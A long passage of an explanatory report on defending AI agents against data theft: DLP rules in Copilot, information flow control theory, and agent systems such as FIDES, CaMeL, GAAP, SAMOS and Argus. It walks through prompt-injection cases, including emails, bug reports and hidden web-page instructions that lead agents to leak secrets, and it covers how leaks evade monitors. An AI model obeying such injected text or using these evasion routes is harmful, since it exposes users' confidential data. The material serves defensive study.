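- A labeled file can still appear among an answer's citations even though Copilot doesn't use its contents. A file called "Offer at $48.50" would reveal the price in its title.

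Google's restrictions on Drive files don't apply to Gemini Enterprise or Gemini in Chrome.

Microsoft's documentation for Agent 365 says DLP can block or audit interactions between agents and people in Teams, email, OneDrive and SharePoint. That would include an email to a stranger, but apparently not a call to another company's web service. The audit log would record that call, since it covers interactions between agents and tools. Microsoft (2026) also announced DLP for apps and agents built with its Foundry tools, but this checks prompts.

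An administrator also has to add new Agent 365 agents to a DLP policy, although they get auditing and data classification automatically. Microsoft warns that an agent can run for months without any policy coverage and that nothing alerts the company. This could easily happen to many agents, since organizations registered more than 50 million in Agent 365 between May and November, according to Microsoft (2026).

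One newer Copilot rule does check origin. It compares the sender's domain with the organization's own list and excludes email from outside, without inspecting the body. Wombatech's *Learn about using Microsoft Purview Data Loss Prevention to protect interactions*, a copy of Microsoft's guide, describes the rule as a preview. The rule should keep an email like EchoLeak's out of Copilot's context, however innocent the wording. But Copilot also couldn't summarize emails from the company's customers or outside lawyers, and the rule wouldn't stop instructions in a shared file or in an email from a colleague's compromised account.

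### A policy that missed two folders

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarized confidential emails even though companies had set policies to prevent it. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes the service advisory in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported the fault on January 21, Microsoft issued the advisory on February 3, and a fix was rolling out by February 10.

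After the fix arrived, Office365ITPros tested Copilot with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot correctly refused to disclose the contents, but its reply showed that it had found an internal reference to the project.

Copilot uses the permissions of the person asking, so the fault shouldn't have shown people emails they couldn't already open. But it put material that companies had tried to keep out into the model's context, where an injected instruction could have reached it. The labels and policies were correct, but Microsoft's code failed to apply them in two folders. Sent Items is an obvious place to test because people's confidential emails end up there.

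### Measuring accuracy

Neither Microsoft's guide to the Copilot rules nor Google's guide to the Gemini rules gives a false alarm or miss rate. A single figure would have limited use anyway, because the rates depend on each organization's data. A card-number pattern might raise almost no false alarms at a law firm and hundreds a day at a warehouse with 16-digit order numbers.

A company can estimate false alarms on its own data by running a rule in simulation or audit mode, which records matches without blocking anything, and checking a sample of the matches. Misses are harder to measure because they don't appear in the log. Staff would have to send test messages containing known secrets, including paraphrased, translated and split versions, and count how many get through. They would need to repeat the tests when the detectors change. Microsoft is updating its built-in detectors, and *Information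 security and compliance* warns that even an improvement in precision could cause unexpected blocks or gaps in existing policies.

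## What does information flow control guarantee in ordinary programs?

The strongest guarantee researchers have proved for information flow control in ordinary programs is that secret data has no effect on anything an outsider can observe. Taint tracking, the lighter version that many practical tools use, only stops a program from sending out a secret or a value computed from one. The program can still reveal the secret by taking different actions depending on what the secret is.

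### Labels, ordering and join

An operating system checks whether a program may open a file, but not what the program does with the contents afterwards. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, proposed giving every piece of data a label that controls where it can go next. The labels need two things:

- An ordering. L₁ ⊑ L₂ means that data labeled L₁ may flow to a place labeled L₂. In the simplest system, public ⊑ secret, but not the reverse.
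- A join. L₁ ⊔ L₂ is the label for anything computed from data with both labels. It is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them.

A label can also be a list of permitted readers, as in the system by Costa and colleagues. A shorter list is more restrictive, so L₁ ⊑ L₂ if everyone on the second list is also on the first. The join is then the intersection. For the earlier example of an email that draws on two documents, with initials for Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan, it is:

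{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The label {B} would also be safe, but it would exclude Carol for no reason. Before the email goes out, the system checks the email's label against the recipient's, so Bob can receive it but Dan can't.

Denning argued that any consistent set of rules has this structure. If the rules let a program store *a* + *b* in some file but not *a* alone, the program could set *b* to zero and store *a* anyway. A finite set of labels with such an ordering and join, plus a least restrictive label, is a lattice.

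### A copy and a branch

In the two programs below, `price` is secret and an outsider receives whatever the program sends. The first program copies the price:

```
out := price
send(out)
```

The second branches on it:

```
if price > 50 then out := 1 else out := 0
send(out)
```

A simple taint tracker follows one rule, which is that a variable gets the join of the labels in the expression assigned to it. In the first program, `out` becomes secret and the tracker stops the `send`. In the second, `out` is assigned a constant, 1 or 0, and constants are public, so the tracker allows the `send` and the outsider learns whether the price is above 50. The copy is an explicit flow and the branch is an implicit flow, a distinction Denning drew in the same paper.

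An obvious repair is to mark anything the program assigns inside a branch that depends on a secret. Fenton had designed a machine that did this. It kept a label for the program's current position, raised the label on entering such a branch and restored it on leaving. That would catch the second program. But if variables' labels change as the program runs, the repair isn't enough, as Denning showed with another of Fenton's examples. Here `a` is secret and is either true or false:

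```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
send(b)
```

| Secret `a` | `c` after line 2 | `b` after line 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| true | false, labeled public | true, labeled public |
| false | true, labeled secret | false, labeled public |

Either way, `b` ends up equal to the secret but labeled public. When `a` is true, `c` stays false, which reveals the secret, so `c` should be labeled secret too. But the assignment that would have raised its label never ran. Denning's solution was to have the compiler work out in advance which variables a branch could change, and insert instructions that raise their labels whichever way the branch goes.

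### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the strongest requirement its standard form. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all the first group's commands would leave what the second group sees unchanged. For every sequence of commands *w* and every user *u* in the second group:

output(*w*, *u*) = output(*w* without the first group's commands, *u*)

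Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of research, give a version for programs. Let *P*(*h*, *l*) be everything an outsider can observe when a deterministic program runs with secret input *h* and public input *l*. Noninterference requires that:

for all *h*, *h*′ and *l*: *P*(*h*, *l*) = *P*(*h*′, *l*)

The program may read the secret, compute with it and save the results somewhere secret. But changing the secret must not change anything the outsider can observe, so the copying program and the branching program both break this rule.

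Taint trackers were popular long before anyone had a general definition of what they guarantee. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, supplied one. Take a single run, list the assignments and outputs it executed, and throw away the tests that selected them. The list defines a function *f* from starting values to outputs. Explicit secrecy requires that, for the *f* from every possible run:

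for all *h*, *h*′ and *l*: *f*(*h*, *l*) = *f*(*h*′, *l*)

If the price is 52, the branching program executes `out := 1` and `send(out)`. Those two commands send 1 whatever the price is, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy. A run at 48 sends 0 and passes for the same reason. Explicit secrecy therefore allows a program to leak a secret through its choice of branch alone, but forbids sending a copy of the secret or the result of a calculation that depends on it.

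Explicit secrecy sounds like a weaker form of noninterference, and it does let more leaks through. But Schoepe and colleagues show that neither property implies the other. In these examples, `h` is secret:

| Program | Noninterference | Explicit secrecy | Simple taint tracker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `send(h)` | Fails | Fails | Stops it |
| `if h > 50 then send(1) else send(0)` | Fails | Passes | Allows it |
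| `if h = 0 then send(h) else send(0)` | Passes | Fails | Stops it if `h` is 0 |
| `send(h - h)` | Passes | Passes | Stops it |

The third program always sends 0, so it reveals nothing. But when `h` is 0, it gets that 0 by copying the secret, so the tracker stops it. This creates a leak, because an outsider who receives nothing instead of a 0 can work out that `h` is 0. Denning warned of a deliberate version, in which a program commits a number of violations equal to the secret and its owner counts them in the error log.

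### Why one run isn't enough

Compare the branching program with one that sends the same number either way:

```
if price > 50 then send(1) else send(0)
if price > 50 then send(1) else send(1)
```

When the price is 52, both programs test the price, take the first branch and send 1. The first program leaks and the second doesn't, but they differ only in code that didn't run. A monitor that has only the record of this run must therefore treat them alike, so it will either allow a leak or block a harmless program.

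Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, identified which policies a monitor of this kind can enforce. It must be possible to tell whether each run follows the policy without looking at other runs, and a run that breaks the policy must do so at a definite point, so that the monitor can step in. The policy "don't use the network after reading a file" meets these conditions, but noninterference doesn't, because it compares pairs of runs. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, defined hyperproperties as policies that apply to a system's whole set of possible runs. Every information flow policy they examined needed this broader definition.

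Noninterference is still enforceable if the system adopts a stricter rule that implies it and accepts that the rule will refuse some harmless programs. One way is to check the code before it runs, using a type system. Each variable has a fixed label, and the checker applies these rules:

- An expression that contains a secret variable is secret.
- A program can't assign a secret expression to a public variable.
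- Inside a branch or loop that depends on a secret, a program can't assign anything to a public variable.

The checker reads both branches, so it rejects Fenton's program. If `c` is public, line 2 breaks the last rule. If `c` is secret, line 3 breaks it, since `b` has to be public for the program to send it. Sabelfeld and Myers credit Volpano and colleagues with the proof that any program that passes such a check satisfies noninterference. Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* described a check simple enough to add to most compilers of the time.

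These rules also reject the harmless program that sends 1 either way, if we treat sending as an assignment to a public variable. A more precise checker could accept that program, but no checker can accept every harmless program and reject every leaky one. Suppose a program tests a secret and, if the test succeeds, runs a calculation before changing a public variable. If outsiders can't observe whether the program finishes, the program is harmless when the calculation never ends, and no algorithm can determine for every calculation whether it ends.

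Once a program has branched on a secret, a strict monitor can treat everything the program does from then on as secret, without working out what the other branch would have done.

All these guarantees depend on what the outsider can observe. The basic type system ignores how long a program takes, so an outsider who times the program may still learn something. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a program whose two branches execute the same number of instructions, but one branch loads into the processor's cache a value that a later step needs, so the program finishes sooner when it takes that branch.

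### Label creep

Treating everything after a secret branch as secret is safe, but it soon makes a program useless. Labels that can only become more restrictive tend to spread until nearly everything is blocked, a problem called label creep. This happens quickly when labels are lists of permitted readers. A memo based on documents labeled {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} has the label {B, C}. If its author adds a fact from a document labeled {C, D, E}, only C may read the memo. If the author then adds a fact from a document labeled {D, E}, nobody may read it.

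Sabelfeld and Myers concluded that label creep made run-time labeling too restrictive for general use. Label creep is less of a problem in a type system. After a branch ends, the checker can restore the earlier label for the program's position, because the program reaches the next line whichever branch it took.

Changing labels can also leak information. Denning pointed out that raising a file's label may hide the file from someone who could read it before, and a program could use the disappearance as a signal.

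### Releasing data on purpose

Even with perfect tracking, noninterference would forbid outputs people need. A login page has to reveal whether a password was correct, which depends on the secret password. An encrypted message likewise depends on the text inside it. Programs therefore need declassification, the deliberate, authorized release of labeled data to someone its label would exclude.

The authorization matters most when data belongs to several parties. In Myers and Liskov's decentralized labels, each owner of the data keeps a separate list of readers, and only people on every list may read it. An owner can add readers to its own list but not to anyone else's. Suppose a memo draws on a company's bid file, which the company lets Ann, Bob and Carol read, and a bank's valuation, which the bank lets Bob, Carol and Dan read. Only Bob and Carol can read the memo. If the company adds Dan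 to its list, he can read it too, because he is already on the bank's. But the company can't give the memo to Ann without the bank's consent.

Schoepe and colleagues give the example of a web server that logs each request it receives. Some requests contain passwords, so explicit secrecy forbids logging them. The programmer can instead remove the password, declassify the rest and log that. Their extended definition lets an outsider learn new information only when the program declassifies something. It doesn't check that the programmer's function removes the password, so a bug that left the password in would leak it without violating the definition.

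An attacker may also try to influence what a program releases. Suppose a program declassifies one line of a file, and outsiders can choose the line number. The programmer meant to release the title, but an attacker asks for the line with the price. Robust declassification, which Zdancewic and Myers proposed, rules this out by requiring that an attacker who can affect the system learn no more than one who only watches it. This assumes that whatever the passive observer learns was meant for release. Costa and colleagues use a form of robust declassification in their system for agents.

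### What TaintDroid gave up

TaintDroid, a taint tracker for Android phones, labels private data, such as the phone's location, and detects when an app sends labeled data to another company over the network. It doesn't track implicit flows. Costa and colleagues cite it as a system limited to explicit secrecy as a practical trade-off between security and usability.

Because of this trade-off, an app could make an exact, unlabeled copy of the location by comparing each digit with 0 through 9 and writing down whichever constant matched. So TaintDroid is best suited to apps whose developers aren't trying to evade it. An app that carelessly passes a location to an advertiser will probably just copy it, but a malicious developer can choose a flow that TaintDroid doesn't track.

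The hole would be hard to close because, as Fenton's program shows, the tracker would have to account for what each untaken branch could have changed. That is hard to work out in a large program and harder in languages such as JavaScript. Cautious estimates would spread labels to much of the phone's data. In *We are Family*, Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld describe the same divide across the field, between full information flow control, which has formal guarantees but limited practical impact, and lightweight taint tracking, which finds bugs but lacks formal assurance. They propose a framework for exploring approaches between the two.

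### More than detection

Even a tracker that ignores implicit flows labels data by its origin, whereas a detector inspects its content. Rewording or encoding the bid price therefore doesn't remove the tracker's label, but someone must first label the source file correctly.

When a tracker is imprecise about the flows it follows, it marks too much data. For example, it stops `send(h - h)` because `h` appears in the expression, even though the result is always 0. Its mistakes on these flows are false alarms, whereas an imprecise detector can also miss leaks.

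The tracker's guarantee also covers every input within its model, including inputs nobody has tested. Schoepe and colleagues proved this for simplified versions of the trackers in Perl, Ruby and two tools for analyzing machine code. If the tracker lets a run finish, the commands in that run would have produced the same output for any value of the secret. A detector's miss rate on test emails provides no such guarantee, because an attacker can search for a wording the detector always misses. Trying different encodings of the price doesn't help an attacker get past a taint tracker, provided the program computes them from the labeled value. The attacker has to find something outside the model, such as a branch, a timing difference or a file that nobody labeled.

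## How is information flow control applied to agents?

Software outside the model does most of the information flow control. It labels the data that each tool returns, treats anything the model writes as possibly based on everything the model has read, and checks the labels before running a tool call. This can stop data theft even when an attacker has tricked the model into helping. But treating all output this way also blocks a lot of ordinary work, so designers try to keep restricted data out of the model's context.

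### Two labels and two rules

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives every piece of data a label with two parts. The confidentiality part lists the permitted readers. The integrity part is either "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have written the data. When data is combined, only readers permitted for every input may read the result, and the result is untrusted if any input was. The user's request starts out trusted and readable by anyone.

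The loop then runs like this:

1. A tool returns data, and a wrapper around the tool attaches a label. For an email, the readers can be the sender and the recipients.
2. FIDES adds the data to the conversation and updates the conversation's label to match.
3. The model answers. FIDES gives the answer the combined label of everything in the prompt.
4. If the answer is a tool call, FIDES checks it against the company's policy and refuses to run it if it fails.
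5. If the call runs, its result gets the combined label of the call, its arguments and the data the tool read. The loop returns to step 2.

The policy can contain two rules. A trusted-call rule lets a consequential tool run only if no untrusted data influenced the call. A reader rule lets data go only to recipients on that data's list of readers.

In the Friday mail summary from the takeover example, a stranger's email tells the assistant to find the bid price and send it out. Suppose the employee and her manager may read the bid file. The week's mail comes from many people, so only the employee may read all of it.

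| Step | Label of the conversation | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee's request | trusted, anyone | |
| `read_mail` | untrusted, {employee} | Runs |
| `search_files` for the bid price | untrusted, {employee} | Runs |
| `send_mail` to the stranger | untrusted, {employee} | Both rules refuse |
| `send_mail` to the manager | untrusted, {employee} | Both rules refuse |

The theft fails even though the model did everything the stranger wanted, but the manager doesn't get the summary either. Label creep has set in quickly, because one week of mail has restricted everything the assistant writes afterwards.

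### Hiding data in variables

FIDES avoids some of this by not showing the data to the model. Before adding a tool result to the conversation, it compares the result's label with the conversation's label. If the result is more restricted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as `mail_0`. The model can use that name as an argument in a later call, and FIDES fills in the contents when it runs the call.

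To write the summary, FIDES uses a second, quarantined model, which can read variables but has no tools. FIDES stores the model's answer in a new variable, which inherits the labels of whatever the model read. The design follows a 2023 proposal by Willison. An injected instruction can still make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary, but it can't make that model send an email. It also can't get untrusted text relabeled as trusted, which *SPA* (2026), a paper on a related system, calls laundering.

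Here is the mail summary again, next to the case where the employee asks the assistant to send the bid price to the company's outside lawyers:

| Step | Summary for the manager | Price for the lawyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee's request | trusted, anyone | trusted, anyone |
| Source, hidden | `mail_0`: untrusted, {employee} | `file_0`: trusted, {employee, manager} |
| Quarantined model's answer, hidden | `summary_0`: untrusted, {employee} | `price_0`: trusted, {employee, manager} |
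| `send_mail`: the call and the address | trusted, anyone | trusted, anyone |
| Trusted-call rule | Allows | Allows |
| Reader rule | Refuses | Refuses |

The model that plans the calls never reads the stranger's email, so it has no reason to look up the bid price. If it opened `mail_0` directly, the conversation would become untrusted and the earlier table would apply.

The trusted-call rule allows the summary because FIDES can require the call and the address to be trusted while letting the body contain untrusted text. The reader rule blocks both emails because the manager wasn't copied on all the mail and the lawyers aren't on the bid file's list. Which rule should take precedence depends on whether the company lets employees release data on their own authority. Costa and colleagues note that enforcing only the trusted-call rule amounts to robust declassification, because an outsider can't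 have caused the release.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post for developers, combines the rules in a sample policy for Teams messages. The software sends a message if the call came from a trusted context or if everyone in the channel may read the contents. Otherwise it asks a person. A policy like this would let both of the employee's emails through. A stricter company could enforce the reader rule every time. Sending the price to the lawyers would then need approval until someone added them to the file's reader list.

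FIDES can therefore distinguish the lawyers from the thief by where the address came from, which a scanner that checks only "$48.50" and an outside address can't do. An address the employee typed is trusted, but one the assistant found in an email signed "your new outside counsel" is untrusted, and FIDES should reject it.

### A yes-or-no answer

For some tasks, the planning model needs information from the hidden data. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to book a meeting if anyone has requested one. The planning model can have the quarantined model check whether any email requests a meeting and require it to return "true" or "false". FIDES can enforce this with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that doesn't fit the required format. The planning model then reads the answer and decides whether to book the meeting.

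An attacker's text in the email can only affect which of two answers is returned. An answer with *k* possible values carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice from eight actions carries at most three. FIDES records the answer's format in its label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would block untrusted text. The same limit applies to secrets, so a yes-or-no answer about the bid file reveals at most one bit of its contents to the planning model.

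The bits from several yes-or-no answers still add up, as they did with the fourteen choices between web pages. Combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so the label doesn't show how many answers the model has opened. A careful policy would have to count the answers separately.

A one-bit answer can also do a lot of damage if it decides whether to pay an invoice. The one-bit limit applies to the decision but not to the details of the action. In the meeting example, the quarantined model extracts the date and attendees in a second answer, which goes into the calendar tool as a variable, so an attacker could choose who gets invited.

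### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using injected instructions that name the agent's own tools. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against an agent using FIDES's variables. With policy checks, no attacks succeeded against either agent. The variables let the agent complete more tasks under those checks.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each version completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking. The averages weight the four environments equally.

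| Version | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| Basic agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

With checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent, and with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the lead was 16 points. How much FIDES's machinery itself reduces task completion also depends heavily on the model. With checks off, FIDES trailed the basic agent by 6.3 points using o1 and by 23.7 using GPT-4o, which often mixed up variable names or failed to use the quarantined model. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

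A better model can't recover all of the lost performance, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids if an outsider could have written the file. About 44% of the banking tasks depend on data in this way, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks. An agent that mostly summarizes and forwards information would lose much less performance than one that works through other people's to-do lists.

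The perfect security score is weaker evidence than it seems. Costa and colleagues marked a field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels already reflected where the attacks would be. A real company would have to guess which fields attackers will use. AgentDojo's own scoring also counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks on. The researchers excluded them after inspection, because cases of this kind involved calls that the policy had blocked or permitted, or attacks that changed only some text. The tests used variables to hide only untrusted data, not confidential data, and left out constrained decoding, so they provide little evidence about the one-bit answers.

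### Leaks through the choice of call

Costa and colleagues prove that their loop can enforce explicit secrecy, which does not prevent the agent from leaking data through its choice of action. In the earlier example, the agent could still reveal the price by choosing which of two web pages to open if the variables `page_a` and `page_b` held their public addresses. The reader rule checks only the argument's label, so it allows either request even after the planning model has opened the bid file.

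Once the model has seen a secret, FIDES could close this gap by refusing every call an outsider might observe. That would bring it close to noninterference, but an assistant that had opened the bid file could no longer load any web page. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive. Their proof also leaves out timing and the length of network packets.

Confidential data can also leave through the agent's final answer, as EchoLeak showed. The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues describe treats replies to the user as harmless, though they note that a policy can check those too. *SPA* checks each item before displaying it, and Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels. Either approach should catch an image URL that contains private data.

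### Dividing the work between agents

If one agent's labels spread too far, a company could give the mail to one agent and the deal files to another. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how much this helps in a simulation that used no language model. They generated random tasks of 20 tool calls, divided them among five agents and marked some of the calls as sensitive. An agent that received sensitive context stayed sensitive for the rest of the task. The researchers counted the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

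With four sensitive calls, sending every message through a central coordinator raised that share by about 5 percentage points compared with letting agents talk directly, because the coordinator picked up every label that passed through it. Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them both helped. But when every agent can talk to every other, the number of connections to monitor grows with the square of the number of agents. Labels still spread even with the best layout, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents need some form of declassification.

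Other methods attach fewer labels to a model's output by estimating which parts of the context influenced it, but the resulting labels are less certain.

### Labels in programs, gateways and the kernel

FIDES attaches its labels to the conversation. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, attaches them to the values in a program. A model reads the employee's request, but none of her mail, and writes something like this:

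```
mail = read_mail(this_week)
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarize", mail)
send_mail(manager, summary)
```

A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy at every tool call. The stranger's email can't add a second `send_mail` call, because the program was complete before the email was opened. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes this as isolating control flow from data flow.

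CaMeL's protection makes an agent less flexible. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-5. It completed 64.6% of the tasks with one try at writing the program and 71.0% when it could rewrite a failed program up to ten times, compared with 80.1% for an unprotected agent. Rewriting is risky because a program that fails halfway may already have sent an email. CaMeL can't carry out a request such as "do what this file says", because it would have to write more of the program after reading the file.

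Stanley and colleagues' system, GAAP, also has the model write a program, but it doesn't trust the model, the company that runs the model, or even the prompt. The user's private data stays in a local database, and the model sees only the names of the entries, such as "date of birth". When the program is about to send private data somewhere new, GAAP asks the user for permission, for example to send the contents of a certain file to a certain address, and stores the answer. It also logs the data it sends to each outside service so that it can restore the original labels if the service later returns the same data.

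With the takeover assistant, GAAP would prompt the employee to allow or refuse sending the bid file to the stranger, and she would presumably refuse. If she allowed sending it to the lawyers, GAAP would not prompt her about that again. This is convenient, but GAAP would then also let the lawyers receive any secrets later added to the file. Users can avoid this by approving a transfer "just once".

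Stanley and colleagues tried three attacks on 20 tasks. GAAP blocked them all, while an unprotected agent leaked data in 75% to 100% of the applicable cases. Without attacks, GAAP completed 76.0% of the tasks, compared with 81.0% for the unprotected agent, and took 13% longer. On AgentDojo, it completed 64.6% of tasks, the same as CaMeL with one try. The permission prompts are probably a larger drawback. The 20 tasks required 55 permissions in 39 separate prompts, and people who see that many prompts tend to start clicking "yes". GAAP also doesn't protect integrity, so an injected instruction could still delete a file or change an appointment. Nor does it protect anything the user types into the prompt, so an employee who wrote "send our $48.50 offer to the lawyers" would disclose the price to the model's provider.

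SAMOS, a simpler system from Ntousakis's master's thesis at Brown University, *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (2026), puts a gateway between the agent and its MCP tools. A developer or administrator labels the data each tool reads and the data it writes as high or low confidentiality, and the gateway keeps one label for the whole session. Neither the model nor the agent's planning software has to change.

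Ntousakis uses the GitHub attack as a case study. Reading the public issue marks the session as low, and the gateway then blocks access to private repositories. Under the same policy, an assistant that had looked at a public web page couldn't open the bid file, even to answer a question from the employee. Ntousakis doesn't measure how much work this blocks. The labels are also a poor fit for tools that handle both public and private data. If a file-reading tool can open both kinds of repository, someone must either split it in two or make it report which kind it opened. The gateway handles only tool calls, so it wouldn't detect an image in a final answer.

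*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus. It works at the lowest level, in the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that handles every file and network connection. When a process (a running program) opens a sensitive file, such as a store of passwords, Argus marks the process. The mark passes to any file the process writes and any process it starts. A marked process can send data to destinations named in the user's request, but Argus pauses any other transfer while a second language model decides whether it fits the request. If the model decides it doesn't, Argus kills only the offending process, and the agent can try another approach.

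Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on 126 attacks, many of which had aims other than stealing data. Averaged over four models, 74.1% of attacks failed with Argus, including those the model itself refused. Argus reduced the success rate by 28.6 percentage points, and agents completed almost as many tasks as before, losing 0.7 points on average. Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted 92% of attacks without Argus and all of them with it. With GPT-5.1, 80% of the attacks that used search results to trigger a leak still succeeded, because their searches and web requests look much like normal work at the kernel level.

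In the same study, CaMeL with GPT-5.1 stopped 54.8% of the attacks and completed 77.0% of tasks, while Argus stopped 61.1% and completed 98.2%. These results don't refute CaMeL's guarantee. Fifteen of the attacks were in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design. The agent also worked by running shell commands, and a good policy is probably much harder to write for a tool that can run any command than for `send_mail`.

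Argus suits coding agents better than office assistants. Its network check uses the address of the server a process connects to. If the takeover assistant sends mail through the company's usual mail service, an email to the lawyers and an email to the stranger go to the same server, so the check can't distinguish them. Argus also can't yet follow data between agents that run as separate process trees.

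| System | What has the labels | Who or what the company must trust | What the system guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FIDES | Messages, tool results and variables | The user's request, the model's setup, the labels and the policy | No explicit flow to people the labels exclude, and no consequential calls that untrusted text caused |
| CaMeL | Values in a program | The user's request, the model that writes the program, the labels and the policy | Injected text can't change the program, and data goes only where the policy allows |
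| GAAP | Values in a program, plus a log of past transfers | GAAP, the user's answers and the descriptions of tools | Outside services and the model's provider learn only the private data that the user approved for them |
| SAMOS | Tools and sessions | The tools, their labels and the gateway | The gateway applies the policy to every MCP call, but Ntousakis gives no formal proof |
| Argus | Processes and files | The kernel, Argus and the user's request | No process sends data without authorization, but a fallible language model grants some of it |

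### Products in 2026

Microsoft has begun putting FIDES into products, though all of it is experimental or off by default. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on May 20 that developers could switch on FIDES in Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The toolkit can block a call that breaks the rules, ask a person to approve it, or just log it, so a company can see how much work the rules would interrupt before enforcing them. It currently supports only Python.

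The post describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A malicious report tells the agent to open a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. The toolkit lets the agent read the report, which makes the conversation untrusted, and open the file, which makes the conversation private. But the commenting tool accepts only public data, so the toolkit blocks the comment or asks for approval.

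This version has three levels of confidentiality (public, private and user identity) instead of lists of readers, and each tool has a fixed maximum level. That works for public comments but not very well for email. If `send_mail` accepted only public data, the assistant couldn't send the bid price to anyone. If it accepted private data, the confidentiality label wouldn't distinguish the lawyers from a stranger, and the company would have to rely on the integrity label alone. However, the toolkit checks the label of the whole conversation, not just the arguments, so it would block the trick with `page_a` and `page_b` if `fetch_url` accepted only public data.

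Missing labels are a bigger worry, because the toolkit will treat the bid price as public if nobody labels the database that contains it. According to the May post, the output of an unlabeled tool would be treated as trusted and public. Microsoft's current documentation gives the default as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed. That description is accurate for injected instructions but not for leaks, since unlabeled data is still treated as public. *APPA* (2026) proposes a more cautious rule for unannotated tools, under which a check passes with partial labels only if it would also pass with the complete ones.

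GitHub's MCP server can now also attach labels if a developer turns the feature on. According to Microsoft, it marks files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. An agent that has read both shouldn't then be able to post publicly, which would stop the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated. But the server doesn't enforce this itself. According to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, the package only defines the labels, and enforcement is left to a separate service. The labels would give a company no protection if its agent ignored them.

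GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, can check the labels if the user sets an experimental flag, but so far the checks cover only some of the GitHub MCP server's tools. For other MCP servers, Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels and policies, including lists of readers. Somebody has to write a labeling function for each tool and either write a policy or choose a built-in one.

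As an easier starting point, Microsoft also suggests using the descriptions that MCP tools can already carry. A tool that only reads data and stays within a closed system could always run. A tool that only reads data but contacts the outside world could run if all its arguments are public. The second rule covers `fetch_url`, so the assistant could still load ordinary web pages but couldn't put the bid price in a web address, provided someone had labeled the price as confidential.

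## What can be learned from the agent's choice of tools?

A monitor can catch many thefts without labeling data or looking inside the model, because a theft usually requires a tool call that the user's task doesn't. The monitor can read the tool's name, its arguments, the destination and earlier calls. The best of these monitors rarely interrupt harmless work, but they miss some leaks. An agent can also reveal a short secret through a series of calls that all look harmless.

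### Lists of destinations

The takeover assistant calls `send_mail` in the Friday summary, in the theft and in the email to the lawyers, so a monitor can't distinguish them by the tool's name. The destination is more informative. An allowlist names the sites or addresses an agent may contact, and the software blocks everything else. In *Permission Denied* (2026), coding agents could reach 205 domains that developers commonly need. All their traffic had to go through a proxy, a server that refused requests to any other domain.

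A monitor has to check connections at a point where it can read their destination. At the operating system level, a connection shows only a numerical address and a port. *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that installing a software package can therefore look the same as sending a file to an attacker. A proxy can be set up to read the domain, the full web address and the contents of each request.

Even then, if the proxy checks only where a connection goes, allowing a domain gives the agent access to the whole service, as in the GitHub leak. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) acknowledges this gap in its own design. Lists of allowed domains are also impractical for an assistant that has to research any topic on the open web, as *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) points out.

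The software can instead take the permitted destination from the user's task. The policies in *Environment Steering* (2026) allow email only to the recipient the task authorized. Such a policy would let the agent send the bid price to the lawyers but not to the stranger, provided the software could match "our outside lawyers" to the right address.

### Secrets in web requests

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily a web page can make an agent send data out. The agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and had a secret in its context. The user always asked it to summarize a page. The software automatically fetched the page and added its title, description and text to the context, including hidden instructions to put the secret in a web request. The researchers tried four hiding places for the instructions, with and without redirects, and told the agent to send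 the secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

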